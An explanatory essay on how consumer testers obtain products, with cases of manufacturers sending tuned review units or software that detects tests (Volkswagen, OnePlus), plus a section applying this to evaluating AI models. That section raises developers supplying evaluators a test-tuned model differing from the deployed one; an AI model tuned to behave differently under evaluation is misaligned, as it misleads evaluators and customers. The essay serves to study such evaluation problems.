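# Buying products anonymously or accepting them from the manufacturer: how testers obtain what they test, and what it means for AI evaluation

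## Two ways of obtaining a product to test

Comparative testing means measuring rival products by the same methods so that buyers can choose between them. Consumer organisations, magazines, review websites and car-safety programmes obtain the products they test in one of two ways. Some accept a review unit, a product that a manufacturer lends or gives to a tester or journalist, often before it goes on sale. Others make an anonymous retail purchase, buying the product through ordinary sales channels at the ordinary price without revealing that they will test it.

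Suppose two reviewers test the same model of graphics card, the part of a computer that draws the picture on the screen. One gets the card from the manufacturer a week before launch, and the other buys it in a shop after launch. Both run the same game on the same kind of computer and measure 100 frames per second. What can each of them tell a reader who is about to buy that card?

Both reviewers know equally well how fast their own card is. The reviewer who bought hers in a shop can also say that her reader will probably get close to 100 frames, because her card came from the same stock as the reader's will, and nobody who packed it knew where it was going. The reviewer with the manufacturer's card can say this only if he assumes that the manufacturer sent a card like the ones in the shops. That may well be true, but he cannot check it without a shop card to compare with his own. TechPowerUp's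 *MSI and ASUS Send VGA Review Samples with Higher Clocks than Retail* (2016) exposed a case in which it was false. Two manufacturers had been sending the site cards that ran faster out of the box than the ones customers bought.

### The unit, the model and the claim

A test can be about the individual unit tested, the model as sold, or a claim by the manufacturer. Testers measure only individual units, but readers care about the model, since they will never own the tester's unit. Readers also want to know whether they can believe the manufacturer's claims.

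An old test of men's shirts shows the difference between findings about a single item, a brand and a claim on a label. Consumers Union (1938), the American organisation now called Consumer Reports, tested 52 shirts, where possible one white and one blue from each line, and washed the collars ten times. Many of the collars had a fused lining, which kept them stiff without starch. One of the two fused collars from the brand Longwear lost its fusing. Consumers Union warned readers not to condemn a whole line of shirts over one or two bad collars, though it added that a single failure did show that the fusing process was not foolproof. It graded Longwear "Also Acceptable" and explained that only the possibility of poor collars had kept the shirt out of the top group. The test also found that collars with labels such as "pre-shrunk" shrank, on average, as much as collars without such labels.

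Testers still reason from very few units. ISO/IEC's *Comparative testing of consumer products and related services* (2017), a guide from the two international standards bodies, accepts that a comparative test often examines a single sample. It assumes that every sample falls within the manufacturer's quality limits, and advises testers to get another if they have substantial doubt that theirs is representative. The guide distinguishes comparative testing from quality control, which examines many samples of one model to see how stable the quality is, and from market surveillance, which checks products and their labels against standards or the law and gives a pass or fail result. In the EU, a public body in each country, called a market surveillance authority, checks whether products on sale obey EU rules.

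For some properties, testing one unit is enough. Consumer Reports (1945) bought three of the first post-war radios in New York stores, including an Imperial whose seller advertised six tubes. The magazine's engineer found that two of the tubes were doing the work of one. After the engineer switched a couple of wires and removed a tube, the radio played as before. One Imperial was enough to discredit the six-tube claim because the redundant tube was part of the circuit's design, so other sets built to that design would also have it.

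Another of the three radios was the Ultradyne. Defects in parts or assembly made the first one the magazine bought practically unusable, so it based its report on a second, which turned out to be the best of the group, though the magazine still considered it a poor buy. A tester who stopped at the first unit would have told readers that the best of the three radios barely worked. This spread in measured performance among units of the same model is usually called unit-to-unit variation, and buying from a shop does not reduce it.

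How well a result for one unit applies to the model therefore depends on how much the units vary and how the tester obtained that one. When a tester buys at random, the error can go either way. The magazine was unlucky with its first Ultradyne, but another shopper might have bought an unusually good one. Buying a few more would show roughly how a typical set performs. If the manufacturer chooses the unit, the error is likely to favour the manufacturer, and testing more supplied units does not correct this because the manufacturer chose those too.

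A bad result from a unit supplied by the manufacturer can be more informative than a good one. The company had every reason to send a card that worked well, so if that card overheats, the ones in the shops are unlikely to be much better. A good result is weaker evidence because a carefully chosen example of a mediocre model would produce it too.

ISO/IEC try to deal with the problem by asking that samples be the same as those available, or intended to be available, to consumers, and that testers select them at random and exclude "special samples". The guide's sampling clause does not require testers to go to a shop, so in principle they could take a box off a pallet in the manufacturer's warehouse. But the clause does seem to rule out letting the manufacturer choose the box, and a tester who accepts whatever arrives in the post cannot show that the manufacturer didn't choose it.

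### Four ways a supplied unit can mislead

The most familiar worry is that a manufacturer may measure a batch of finished units and send reviewers the best ones. Reviewers call such a unit a golden sample, meaning one picked or prepared because it performs better than typical production units. (In manufacturing, the phrase can also mean an approved reference unit, which is legitimate.) A unit picked this way may come from the ordinary assembly line and fall well within the manufacturer's quality limits, so the assumption that every sample falls within those limits doesn't rule out selection.

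Preparation goes further than selection, because the manufacturer changes the unit before handing it over. It might load different settings, as with the graphics cards of 2016, replace a weak part, or have a skilled technician do by hand what the assembly line does in seconds. Car manufacturers regularly have the opportunity to do this. Most motoring journalists cannot buy every car they write about, so they borrow from a press fleet, which the manufacturer maintains. The manufacturer therefore services the car before a review that it hopes will be good. Even without any trickery, the car may be better maintained than an owner's would be. Preparation can also change properties that are the same in every unit, which selection cannot do. If every card leaves the factory with the same speed setting, the manufacturer cannot select one with a faster setting, but a technician can change the setting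 in a minute.

Even if a supplied unit is typical when it is reviewed, the review can mislead readers later. The manufacturer might switch to a cheaper component six months afterwards, keep the same name and box, and tell nobody. This practice, called silent substitution, can make an accurate review out of date without anyone having deceived the reviewer.

The last problem is pressure on the reviewer. A reviewer who depends on free early units has a reason not to annoy the companies that send them. Early access often comes with an embargo, an agreed time before which the reviewer may not publish. If the embargo ends on launch day, everyone who accepted a unit can publish that morning, while a reviewer who insists on buying has yet to get the product. This makes early access valuable, and the manufacturer decides who keeps getting it. Even if nothing is wrong with the unit, readers cannot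 tell whether this pressure affected the verdict.

Buying a product anonymously prevents the manufacturer from choosing or tuning the unit for the tester, as long as the manufacturer really cannot identify the buyer. The unit may still be unusually good or bad by chance, which testers can address by buying another.

Buying from a shop reduces the problem of later change but doesn't remove it. A shop unit comes from actual production, so the tester avoids any difference between an early review unit and the version sold in shops, but the manufacturer may still change the product afterwards. ISO/IEC ask that results represent the product on the market at the time of sampling, and that the report make clear when the tester acquired the samples. This is a modest demand and probably the right one. The date lets readers see how old the evidence is, although testers can find out whether the product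 has changed only by buying it again.

Buying products also reduces the pressure a manufacturer can put on a tester, but does not remove it. A manufacturer cannot threaten to withhold free units from someone who never takes them, and a buyer has no embargo to accept. But the manufacturer can still withdraw advertising or threaten to sue, so a tester needs independent funding as well as independently obtained units. The two best-known organisations that buy what they test both do without advertising. Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* describes a nonprofit that relies mostly on members and donors, and Stiftung Warentest, its German counterpart, publishes its magazines without adverts.

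### Two organisations that buy what they test

Consumers Union received its charter on February 6, 1936, at a time that Consumer Reports' *90 Years of Impact* describes as one of unfettered advertising claims and patchwork regulation. Its founder, Arthur Kallet, had been secretary of an older testing group, Consumers' Research, and brought along colleagues who had resigned or lost their jobs there. According to Time's *Guinea Pigs' Friends*, they also took over that group's central idea of testing the advertised claims of branded goods impartially in laboratories and selling the results to members. The German parliament founded Stiftung Warentest on December 4, 1964. Business had lobbied hard against it, and the Federation of German Industries argued that advertising already told consumers enough. DW's *German Consumer Watchdog Turns 40* reports that the founding became possible only after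 the former chancellor Konrad Adenauer had intervened and two courts had ruled in favour of comparative testing. Stiftung Warentest first tested sewing machines and puree mixers.

Consumers Union, now Consumer Reports, committed itself early on to buying the products it tested. The notice at the front of its September 1938 issue told members that samples were "in almost all cases bought on the open market". The notice also declared that the organisation had no connection with any commercial interest. Buying samples may have been part of that independence, but the notice gave no reason for it. By 1945 the wording was "in practically all cases", and the organisation's own shoppers did the buying. Consumer Reports now pays the full retail price for all the products behind its ratings and accepts no samples for testing. Stiftung Warentest also buys anonymously from retailers.

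Later writers have supplied the missing reason, though they differ on what it is. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Consumers Union of the United States* says the preference for purchased over donated products helps maintain the organisation's credibility and objectivity. Rees Sheridan, in *Tried and trusted*, a profile for the magazine Monocle, wrote that secret buying guards against unrepresentative items cherry-picked by manufacturers. The first reason concerns the tester's independence, and the second concerns the unit tested. An honest reviewer can still publish a wrong number if the card is a golden sample, and even when the card is ordinary, a reviewer can go easy on the company that sent it. Buying helps with both problems, which may be why nobody in 1938 said which one they meant.

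### The same question for AI models

AI evaluators have a similar choice. A developer usually sells access to a model through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. An outside evaluator can pay for that access like anyone else, or can accept a version from the developer, perhaps before release. The developer could supply a different version from the one it sells, such as one tuned for the test, an earlier one, or one without the safeguards (the refusal training, filters and routing that limit what a deployed model will do).

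Sometimes an evaluator wants a version that customers cannot buy. Someone who needs to know what a model could do with its safeguards off, for example, can get that version only from the developer. The result then applies to the version supplied, and the evaluator still needs an argument for extending it to the version on sale. Similarly, customers can learn something from a high score in a developer's launch announcement only if they will get the same model that was tested.

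An evaluator who buys access to a model at the ordinary price avoids getting a hand-picked review unit, just as a tester does by buying a graphics card. But the tester keeps the card and can measure it again in a year, whereas a model behind an API stays on machines that someone else controls, and the operator can replace it between one request and the next without changing its name. How much, then, can evaluators learn from the access that any customer can buy? And when they need something that only the developer can supply, how can they tell how it relates to what customers use?

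## How Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest buy what they test

Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest buy products anonymously as one step in a longer process. At Stiftung Warentest, manufacturers are involved in some of the other steps. Industry experts learn weeks in advance what kind of product it will test, and each manufacturer sees the measurements of its own product before readers do. Whether this defeats the purpose of buying anonymously depends on which information has to stay secret.

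### Choosing the models

Consumer Reports decides for itself which products to rate. Its researchers study consumer demand and what members care about most, using search-engine trends and technical data from government, universities and industry. Editorial, technical and research staff then use these findings and members' suggestions to draw up a testing schedule.

Stiftung Warentest does much the same, with more outside advice. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), staff survey what is on sale, set selection criteria and then pick the products. The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2009) describes the criteria in more detail in a guide for the industry experts who advise the foundation. A test of washing machines, for example, might cover only front-loaders that spin at about 1,400 revolutions a minute. Within that segment, the foundation considers each model's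 price, market share and nationwide availability. It also wants to know which models are the same machine sold under different names. Manufacturers know this best, and the BDI warns its experts to think carefully before revealing it.

### In the shop

Consumer Reports buys products through staff shoppers and anonymous "secret shoppers", who shop where consumers do. A given television model should be much the same in Boston and Phoenix, but house paint and food can vary by climate or region, so the organisation buys these across the country. Tests of paint bought only near the laboratory in New York State could mislead readers in Arizona, even if the testing was otherwise sound.

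Cars are harder to buy discreetly because they are expensive and somebody has to register them, but the organisation buys dozens a year from ordinary dealers without telling them what the cars are for. Staff drive each car for about 2,000 miles before formal testing, because new engines, brakes and tyres need some use before they perform normally. The organisation sells the cars after testing. It sometimes rents a new model from the manufacturer to give readers an early impression, but it rates only cars it has bought from dealers, which seems a sensible compromise.

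Stiftung Warentest has its own department for buying test samples. To test services, it sends trained testers who pose as customers and record what happens. In 2023 it examined six chains of opticians, using five typical cases of poor eyesight. All six earned only the second-lowest of five grades for fitting the frames, and four did no better at centring the lenses. An optician who recognised a tester could take more trouble over her glasses than over other customers', so she has to stay anonymous until she has collected them, whereas someone buying a washing machine for a test usually has to stay anonymous only until it has left the shop.

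Which?, the British consumer organisation, also buys the products it tests, as does RTINGS, a Canadian website that reviews televisions, headphones and other goods. RTINGS keeps many of its units so it can measure them again after a software update or compare them side by side with a newer model.

Consumer organisations also pool their tests. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest took part in joint tests of smartphones, cameras, televisions, child car seats and several other products through International Consumer Research and Testing, an association of consumer organisations. The partners can test more models by sharing laboratory costs, but they must assume that a model is the same in every country where they publish the result, an assumption Consumer Reports does not make about paint.

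### From the shop to the laboratory

Consumer Reports tests products in its own laboratories, of which it has 63. Stiftung Warentest commissions independent laboratories that follow its specifications.

The foundation lists no exceptions to its rule of buying anonymously. But the BDI guide advises industry experts to discuss, where necessary, how many samples the foundation obtains and how it obtains them, so the procedure seems to leave some room for unusual products. One difficult case is an appliance whose instructions require the manufacturer's customer service to put it into operation. The experts then have to discuss how to do this properly at the laboratory. If the manufacturer sends its own technician, he will almost certainly realize he is in a testing laboratory, and he could adjust the machine even though the manufacturer didn't choose it.

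The number of units a tester needs depends partly on how surprising the result is. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest gave two Maxi-Cosi child seats its lowest grade because it had found naphthalene, a suspected carcinogen, in a label warning about airbags. The supplier disputed the finding and asked a Munich court to stop the foundation from repeating it. If the foundation had tested only one seat, readers might have wondered whether the label had picked up the chemical by accident. But it had three samples that clearly exceeded the limit it had taken from a German safety mark for toys. The court rejected the application without a hearing, and an appeal failed.

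No tester could buy enough units to find out how often a model breaks down in ordinary homes, so Consumer Reports asks people who already own one. In a typical year it invites about 3 million members to take product surveys covering up to 40 categories, and it combines their answers with its laboratory results. If the unit in the laboratory happened to be unusually sturdy, the owners' answers would probably contradict the laboratory results. However, the answers arrive late, because people have to use a product for a while before they can report that it broke.

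Testing wears out or destroys many samples. To find out how a beard trimmer ages, Stiftung Warentest has it cut horsehair on a test rig until it has done the equivalent of seven years' work. A 2023 test of cordless lawnmowers was meant to simulate ten years of use, but one mower caught fire and burned the rig and other mowers awaiting testing. The fire reduced its battery to a charred block, and nobody could establish the cause. The foundation published the test without durability verdicts. In its practical tips for companies, the BDI points out that they can buy back test samples some months after publication. A manufacturer that doubts a bad result can then take apart the unit that was tested.

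### What the testing costs

Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million in a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services. Stiftung Warentest spent €7.3 million on its investigations in 2023, about 12 percent of its total spending. That figure excludes staff salaries and combines the price of the samples with the laboratories' fees. The two sums are not comparable, because the Consumer Reports figure covers rating and reviewing and probably includes work that Stiftung Warentest counts under salaries.

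Stiftung Warentest's money paid for 133 product tests, 72 tests of services, and many market surveys and reports. The foundation counts 34,422 products examined that year, but almost 25,000 of them were investments and pensions, which staff can often compare without buying any. The five fields in which it carried out product tests account for 3,370. Those fields also include some services, so it tested at most 3,370 different goods in a laboratory.

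Both organisations also earn some money from manufacturers. Companies that want to advertise with Stiftung Warentest's logo must buy a licence, which costs from €11,300 for one year to €65,200 for three years with cinema and television included. These licences brought in €5.7 million in 2023, about 9 percent of the foundation's income. Consumer Reports sells subscriptions to its test and survey data, and manufacturers are among the customers. A manufacturer that buys a licence is paying to advertise a grade it already has, not for the grade itself, but the foundation would sell few licences if it never gave good grades.

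### What manufacturers know in advance

Industry has two formal routes into the German tests. One is the Advisory Council of Stiftung Warentest, which has six consumer representatives, six industry representatives and six independent experts. The council can propose tests and object to planned ones. According to the statutes, as quoted by the BDI, the foundation's board can bring a plan back to another meeting if the council objects to it. If three-quarters of all council members then object in writing, the board may go ahead only with the unanimous consent of the supervisory board. Three-quarters of 18 members means 14, so the six industry representatives would need at least eight other members to join them to trigger that requirement.

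The other route is an expert committee that the foundation appoints for each comparative test. It has three to ten members, including at least one consumer representative, one supplier representative and one independent expert. They discuss which segment of the market to test, how to measure the products and how much weight to give each result. The foundation chairs the meeting and makes the final decisions, but must give written reasons if it departs from the majority on a serious point.

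The industry knows that a test is coming throughout this process. Under the rules the BDI described in 2009, the foundation gives the council 18 days' notice of a planned test. It then normally allows at least four weeks for nominations to the expert committee and sends invitations at least four weeks before the committee meets. Together, these periods total more than two months. The BDI passes the request for nominations to trade associations, which pass it to companies, so quite a few people hear of it. Committee members must keep the plans confidential until publication, but they may consult specialists in their own industry who agree to do the same.

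Anonymous buying still works when the industry knows about a test, provided that nobody in it knows which machine the foundation will buy. A washing machine manufacturer with two months' warning knows that the foundation will test front-loaders, but the committee does not discuss brands or models, and the manufacturer doesn't know which shop the buyer will visit. To be sure that the foundation gets a better machine, the manufacturer would have to improve every machine it sends to the shops, and even then the buyer might pick one from older stock. This would cost much more than preparing one machine for a reviewer, and customers would get better machines too, at least until the manufacturer changed them back.

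The risk is greater for changes that cost almost nothing per machine. A manufacturer that knows the draft test programme could, for instance, alter the software of its standard wash cycle to suit the measurements. It could make that change to every machine, so the tester's buyer would get an altered one from any shop.

Once the test programme is final, the foundation sends it to every supplier whose product it intends to include, so manufacturers then know for certain that they are involved. If the foundation is still buying samples at that point, a manufacturer could influence what the buyers find, especially if it makes a rare or expensive model that only a few dealers stock.

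After the measurements, the foundation writes to each supplier again with advance notice of the main measured values for its own product, but not the grades. The notice should also include the tested unit's serial number and date of manufacture, if it has them. The supplier then has a reasonable time to object before publication. According to the BDI guide, the notice is meant to catch test mistakes and faulty samples. The guide encourages manufacturers to ask for a retest if their product's result looks like an outlier.

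This is a useful safeguard for a tester who has bought only one or two units, since the manufacturer has thousands of others to compare them with. But a manufacturer whose machine does surprisingly well has good reason not to protest, so the notice can remove unlucky results but not lucky ones. To correct for this, a tester would also have to buy a second unit of anything that did much better than expected.

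Advance notice doesn't catch every mistake either. In January 2021 the foundation published a test that gave a Pyrexx smoke detector its lowest grade. Pyrexx failed to get an injunction and then sued in Frankfurt. Stiftung Warentest withdrew the grade in February 2024, after a court-appointed expert and experts the foundation had consulted itself concluded that the test conditions had disadvantaged the detector. Buying the detector in a shop could not have prevented this, because the fault was in the test. The case is a good argument for letting manufacturers comment on the methods, provided they have no say over the sample.

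Companies can also try openly to influence which products the foundation buys. The BDI suggests that they ask for a change to the selection or the date of a test if, for example, a new generation of products is about to come out or the foundation tested nearly identical ones too recently. These can be good reasons. Readers gain little from a test of machines that will leave the shops next month. But a company can also make the same argument to protect a poor current model, and the foundation has to judge which is the case. The BDI does tell its experts to give objective advice and not to represent their own firms.

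### Ways around an anonymous purchase

Testers lose their anonymity most simply when someone recognises the buyer. A shopper who regularly buys five vacuum cleaners at once will soon stand out. It helps to use many shoppers and many shops, and to buy in small quantities. The advance notice creates another risk, because a manufacturer may be able to use the serial number to trace a unit to the retailer that sold it. After several tests, the manufacturer might notice that the foundation favours certain shops.

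Online orders are riskier, particularly when the manufacturer runs the shop, because it can see the buyer's name, means of payment and delivery address before anyone packs the box. Ordering a washing machine to Stiftung Warentest's headquarters on Lützowplatz in Berlin would reveal who was buying it. Testers can have goods delivered to private addresses, though they would have to change these from time to time. Buying a boxed product off the shelf avoids the problem.

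Testers find it harder to stay anonymous after the purchase when a product connects to the internet. To test a television or a smartphone, they usually have to register an account and install updates. If the account or the network reveals who they are, the manufacturer could in principle send that device different software. The device would then no longer match the ones other customers have, even though the testers bought it anonymously. They could check for this by comparing it with a second unit set up elsewhere under another name.

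Buying anonymously also doesn't hide the test itself, and testers have good reasons to publish their methods. The BDI guide calls for the foundation to describe its methods in enough detail for a company's laboratory to repeat them. Since 2001, the foundation has also used what it calls continuous testing for products that change quickly. One committee advises it for up to two years, and the test programme stays the same for as long as possible, so new models can go straight into the comparison. This also lets a manufacturer develop a product knowing how the foundation will measure it.

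Consumers would often want manufacturers to prepare for a test. Consumer Reports notes that some companies use its testing standards in their own quality control, and a dishwasher that passes a realistic test because its makers practised on it still cleans dishes well. Preparation becomes a problem when a product can detect the test and behave differently in everyday use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only then. Buying one of these cars anonymously from a dealer would not have helped, because they all had the software. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

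## Review units that differ from the ones on sale

Besides picking out a golden sample, a manufacturer can change an ordinary unit's settings or firmware (the software stored in the product), or build or tune a unit specially for the tester. Testers have to look for different things to detect each practice.

A tester can often detect changed firmware by extracting it and comparing it with the firmware on a shop-bought unit, and can find special parts by taking the unit apart. But a unit hand-picked from normal production has ordinary firmware and parts, so the tester has to measure other units to find out whether it is better than they are.

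### Faster settings

The graphics cards of 2016 are the clearest case of changed settings, because TechPowerUp could reverse the change. MSI's GeForce GTX 1080 Gaming X, for example, has three speed profiles, which from slowest to fastest are Silent Mode, Gaming Mode and OC Mode (for "overclocking"). Cards sold in shops started up in Gaming Mode, but the ones MSI sent to reviewers started up in OC Mode. This raised the chip's base speed from 1,683 to 1,708 MHz and its boost speed from 1,822 to 1,847 MHz, so the reviewers' cards ran about 1.5 percent faster.

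The site compared its review card with a retail one using GPU-Z, a program that displays a graphics card's specifications. It then copied the retail firmware onto the review card, and the speeds matched the retail card's exactly, so the extra speed had come from the firmware and not from a better chip. The site's old reviews showed that MSI had been sending reviewers cards with faster firmware for years, though it didn't do so with every card. ASUS seemed to have started only recently.

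ASUS confirmed that it had set the press samples of its ROG Strix GeForce GTX 1080 OC and GTX 1070 OC graphics cards to OC Mode. In a statement that the hardware site PC Perspective published in full, the company said it had wanted to save reviewers time, since they would mainly judge the cards on maximum performance. Buyers could select the same mode in an app that came with the card.

This reply is partly right. The hardware was the same, and a buyer could get the reviewer's speed free with a few clicks. But ASUS also said that press and retail cards did not differ in performance, which is true only for buyers who install the app and change the mode. TechPowerUp thought the practice had probably begun because reviewers don't usually install such software. If a rival sent its card in the ordinary mode, readers would be comparing one company's fast setting with another's default. ASUS described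 Gaming Mode as the best balance between performance and quiet, so a card in OC Mode may also have misled reviewers about noise. ASUS could have saved reviewers just as much time by telling them which mode was on.

PC Perspective guessed that the gain in real performance might be about 1 percent, which no player would notice. However, cards from different companies often use the same chip and perform almost identically, so 1 percent can decide which comes first in a chart. The day after the story broke, PC Perspective received new firmware that put its ASUS cards into the retail mode, but it was still waiting for an answer from MSI.

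Firmware differences can be accidental, and they can even hurt the manufacturer. TechPowerUp had earlier found that AMD's press samples of another card, the Radeon HD 4830, could use only 560 of their 640 processing units. This made the cards significantly slower, and AMD quickly sent out a correction. A tester who finds a difference therefore needs to ask whether it was deliberate.

### The AMD cards of 2013

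It is much harder to show that a manufacturer picked a good unit. In late 2013 several hardware sites found that Radeon R9 290X cards from AMD ran faster than cards from shops. The new card's speed was bound to vary, because AMD had designed it to run as fast as it could, up to 1,000 MHz, and to slow down to as little as 727 MHz when it got too hot. In the default Quiet Mode the fan turned slowly, so a slightly hotter chip or a slightly weaker fan could make a card noticeably slower.

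Tom's Hardware's *The Cause Of And Fix For Radeon R9 290X And 290 Inconsistency* compared a press card with two retail cards, one from Sapphire and one from Asus. In the game Battlefield 4, the press card was 9 percent faster than the Sapphire and 18 percent faster than the Asus. The tester then raised the retail cards' fan speeds to match the press card's and measured again.

| Card | Fan speed as supplied | Average chip speed as supplied | Average chip speed with fans matched |
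|---|---|---|---|
| Press card from AMD | about 2,050 rpm | 917 MHz | 917 MHz |
| Sapphire, retail | just under 1,950 rpm | 809 MHz | 852 MHz |
| Asus, retail | about 1,850 rpm | 727 MHz | 792 MHz |

AMD denied picking cards for reviewers and blamed uneven fan speeds, as bit-tech's *AMD denies cherry-picking R9 290, 290X review cards* (2013) reported. The cards' software had set each fan to a percentage of its maximum voltage, but some fans turned faster than others at the same percentage. On November 8 AMD released a new driver that instead set a target speed for the 290X's fan, which was 2,200 revolutions per minute in Quiet Mode.

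The fans clearly accounted for some of the difference, but not all of it. Matching the fans closed only about a third of the gap in chip speed for the Asus and two fifths for the Sapphire. Tom's Hardware found that the press card was still more than 11 percent faster than the Asus in the game, and 7 percent faster than the Sapphire.

A gap also remained after AMD's correction. PC Perspective's *Another retail card reveals the results* (2013) compared a Sapphire card the reviewer had bought with his press sample during 25 minutes of the game Metro: Last Light. Both fans now turned at about 2,200 revolutions per minute. The cards performed identically for nearly three minutes, so a very short test would have missed the difference. Then the retail card slowed down earlier and further, and it averaged 869 MHz over the whole run, compared with 930 MHz for the press card. In the louder Uber Mode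 the gap almost vanished, at 996 against 999 MHz, though the retail card's fan had to turn about 200 revolutions per minute faster.

Another site suspected the firmware. Legit Reviews' *AMD Radeon R9 290X Press Sample Versus Retail* (2013) describes a test in a warm computer case, where the press card averaged 73.6 frames per second and the retail card 65.5. The two cards' firmware had the same version number but different part numbers. The retail card reached 72.5 frames per second after the reviewer copied the press card's firmware onto it.

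This is weaker evidence than the similar experiment that settled the question about MSI in 2016. The MSI firmware contained a fixed speed setting that anyone could read, while the AMD card's speed depended on its temperature. AMD told Legit Reviews that the press and retail firmware did not differ and asked it to triple-check. The retail card, still running its original firmware, then ran slowly in one test and faster in the next because its fan had sped up partway through. If a card's speed can change that much without a firmware change, a single improvement after a firmware swap could be a coincidence.

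Other comparisons gave AMD some support. The Swedish site SweClockers found a drop of only 1 to 2 frames per second in Quiet Mode, according to DV Hardware. PC Perspective (2014) reported that HardOCP tested two press cards against two retail ones and concluded that all 290X cards varied, wherever they came from.

If AMD had sent out press cards at random rather than picking them, some retail cards should have been faster than the press samples and others slower. In a statement reprinted in *AMD Issue Statement On R9 290X Performance Variability* (Harmer, 2013), AMD agreed that it would expect differences in both directions, but said that most reported results were "biased towards the low side". It was still investigating.

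That pattern is suspicious, but there are innocent explanations. Sites that found no difference had less reason to publish. AMD had also said that the fan problem affected certain batches, so the press cards may all have come from an early batch that happened to have good fans. The PC Perspective reviewer had one of each card and thought he would need dozens to say anything definite about AMD's methods. The charge that AMD picked faster cards for reviewers remains unproven. Still, someone who bought a 290X because of the reviews could easily have got a slower card than the reviewer's.

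### A phone that recognised the test

In June 2017 reviewers received the OnePlus 5, a new smartphone, about ten days before they could publish. XDA Developers, a website about phone software, found that the review unit's software contained a list of benchmark apps, including Geekbench 4 and AnTuTu, which reviewers use to measure a phone's speed. When the phone detected one of these apps, it kept its smaller, power-saving processor cores at their top speed of 1.9 GHz.

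To prove this, the site ran a copy of Geekbench without the usual identifying names, so that the phone would not recognise it, and recorded the processor's speed every tenth of a second. The small cores were at top speed in 95 percent of readings with the ordinary version from the app store, but in only 24.4 percent with the disguised one. With all the cores working together, the phone scored over 6,700 points on the ordinary version and never reached 6,500 on the disguised one. Recognising the test raised the phone's scores by about 5 percent on average, enough to put it ahead of other phones with the same processor. In a long graphics test that was also on the list, the outside of the phone reached more than 50°C, which would be uncomfortable to hold.

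XDA Developers first thought this was a trick on reviewers, and expected OnePlus to remove the code from the phones it sold. OnePlus replied that it wanted people to see the phone's true potential and had set all phones, "media and consumer", to do this. The site then updated its report to say that the company had not tampered with review units and that customers' phones behaved the same way.

OnePlus's reply therefore clears it of sending reviewers a special phone, but not of misleading them. A customer who ran Geekbench at home would get the same high score as the reviewer, but the phone would run that fast in hardly any other app. As with the Volkswagen diesels, buying the phone anonymously would not have helped. A tester can catch this by disguising the test, or by adding tests that the manufacturer has probably not listed. The benchmark 3DMark was not on OnePlus's list, and the phone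 did nothing unusual when running it.

### Specially built cars and tyres

Jim Wangers, who worked for Pontiac's advertising agency, supplied two GTOs to Car and Driver at the end of 1963. The magazine used the blue one for ordinary driving and cornering, and the red one only for acceleration. The red car reached 60 mph in 4.6 seconds and covered a quarter mile in 13.1 seconds.

The biggest engine a customer could order in a 1964 GTO was 389 cubic inches (6.4 litres). At Wangers's request, Pontiac's engineers had replaced it in the red car with a 421-cubic-inch engine (6.9 litres) from a larger model, according to Hagerty's *Jim Wangers’ secretly-prepped ‘64 GTO from Car and Driver’s cover is alive*. They also fitted a different gearbox and a rear axle geared for acceleration. The factory had left out the sound insulation and the sealant between the body panels to save weight. Wangers ordered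 the car with power steering, an electric aerial and fancy hubcaps so that it would look like one any dealer might have in stock.

This case is very well proven. Wangers admitted the engine swap in his 1998 memoirs. Old Cars Weekly's *Car of the Week* reports that the surviving production sheet also has instructions to tag the car for Wangers and to "delete all insulation". Car and Driver told its readers that a dealership, Royal Pontiac, had tuned both cars, but did not mention the bigger engine, according to Curbside Classic (2018).

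The magazine could have checked the casting numbers on the engine block, which should have identified the larger engine, and weighed the car, which might have revealed the missing insulation. Its own figures were also suspicious. A reader of Curbside Classic estimated that a car of that weight would need about 450 horsepower at the wheels to reach 115 mph by the end of a quarter mile, as the red car did. Pontiac advertised 348 for the engine. According to figures posted by another reader, a GTO tested by the magazine Car Life that June took 6.6 seconds to reach 60 mph. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Car Life Road Test* points out that even that car was not ordinary, because Pontiac's engineers had checked it over before handing it to Car Life.

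The best-known modern accusation, against Ferrari, rests mainly on the word of the British motoring journalist Chris Harris, who published "How Ferrari Spins" on the website Jalopnik in February 2011. He wrote that a Ferrari 360 Modena from the press fleet had reached 100 mph two seconds sooner than a customer's car he had tested. He also described putting a 430 Scuderia on a rolling road, a set of rollers for measuring a car's power, and finding that its supposedly standard tyres stuck to the rollers. Motoring Research's *This is how Top Gear's Chris Harris was BANNED from driving Ferraris* repeats both stories. Harris also claimed that Ferrari had wanted to know in advance which track he would use for a 2007 test of the 599 GTB, so that it could tune the car to suit. According to HotCars, he wrote that it took two cars and a team of engineers to match the factory's performance figures for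 the later 458.

Ferrari took a month to answer. Its communications director, Stefano Lai, told the Daily Telegraph that the charges were untrue and that most Ferrari owners did not care about such things, according to Jalopnik's *How Ferrari Responds*. The article also reports that dozens of other journalists had told Jalopnik similar stories, but gives no names or measurements. Ferrari also stopped lending cars to Harris for a time.

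A writer for the British car magazine Autocar disagreed with Harris. He described how Ferrari had sent fresh tyres and a test driver when the magazine tested a 458 Speciale. He found the driver an unnecessary intrusion but did not believe that Ferrari habitually supplied unrepresentative cars. Customers can buy fresh tyres of the standard type, but passing off a softer type as standard would be cheating, and the two look alike from a distance.

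Harris's comparison of the two Modenas is the most useful part of his account, because two seconds is a large difference between cars that should be the same. But he compared only one press car with one customer's car, and the customer's car may have been unusually slow. To prove the charge, someone would have had to inspect the press car's engine and tyres before Ferrari took it back, or time it against several customers' cars on the same day. Harris's account is plausible but unproven, and Ferrari did not address the measurements in its denial.

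The evidence is better for tyres, because a manufacturer has admitted the practice. In February 2016 the Finnish company Nokian Tyres (2016) said it had supplied tyres for magazine tests that differed from the ones customers bought. It said the tyres differed in characteristics, not quality. For a test, the company had tried to improve one of a tyre's dozens of characteristics by a few percent at the expense of another.

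Drivers may not find this distinction reassuring. A softer rubber, for example, might grip better but wear out sooner, and a magazine that measured grip but not wear would report only the improvement. Such a change would be hard to see. A laboratory could measure the rubber's hardness, but the surest check is to buy the same model later and repeat the test. Nokian says the most important testers now do this.

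The Finnish newspaper Kauppalehti had published the story first. According to *Nokian Admits Cheating Tire Tests For 10 Years*, the newspaper drew on interviews and internal emails to report that the practice had gone on for ten years. Nokian did not confirm that figure. In *Our products have always been safe* (2016), Nokian Tyres apologised and said that its new rules forbade designing or making tyres only for media tests.

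### How common the practice is

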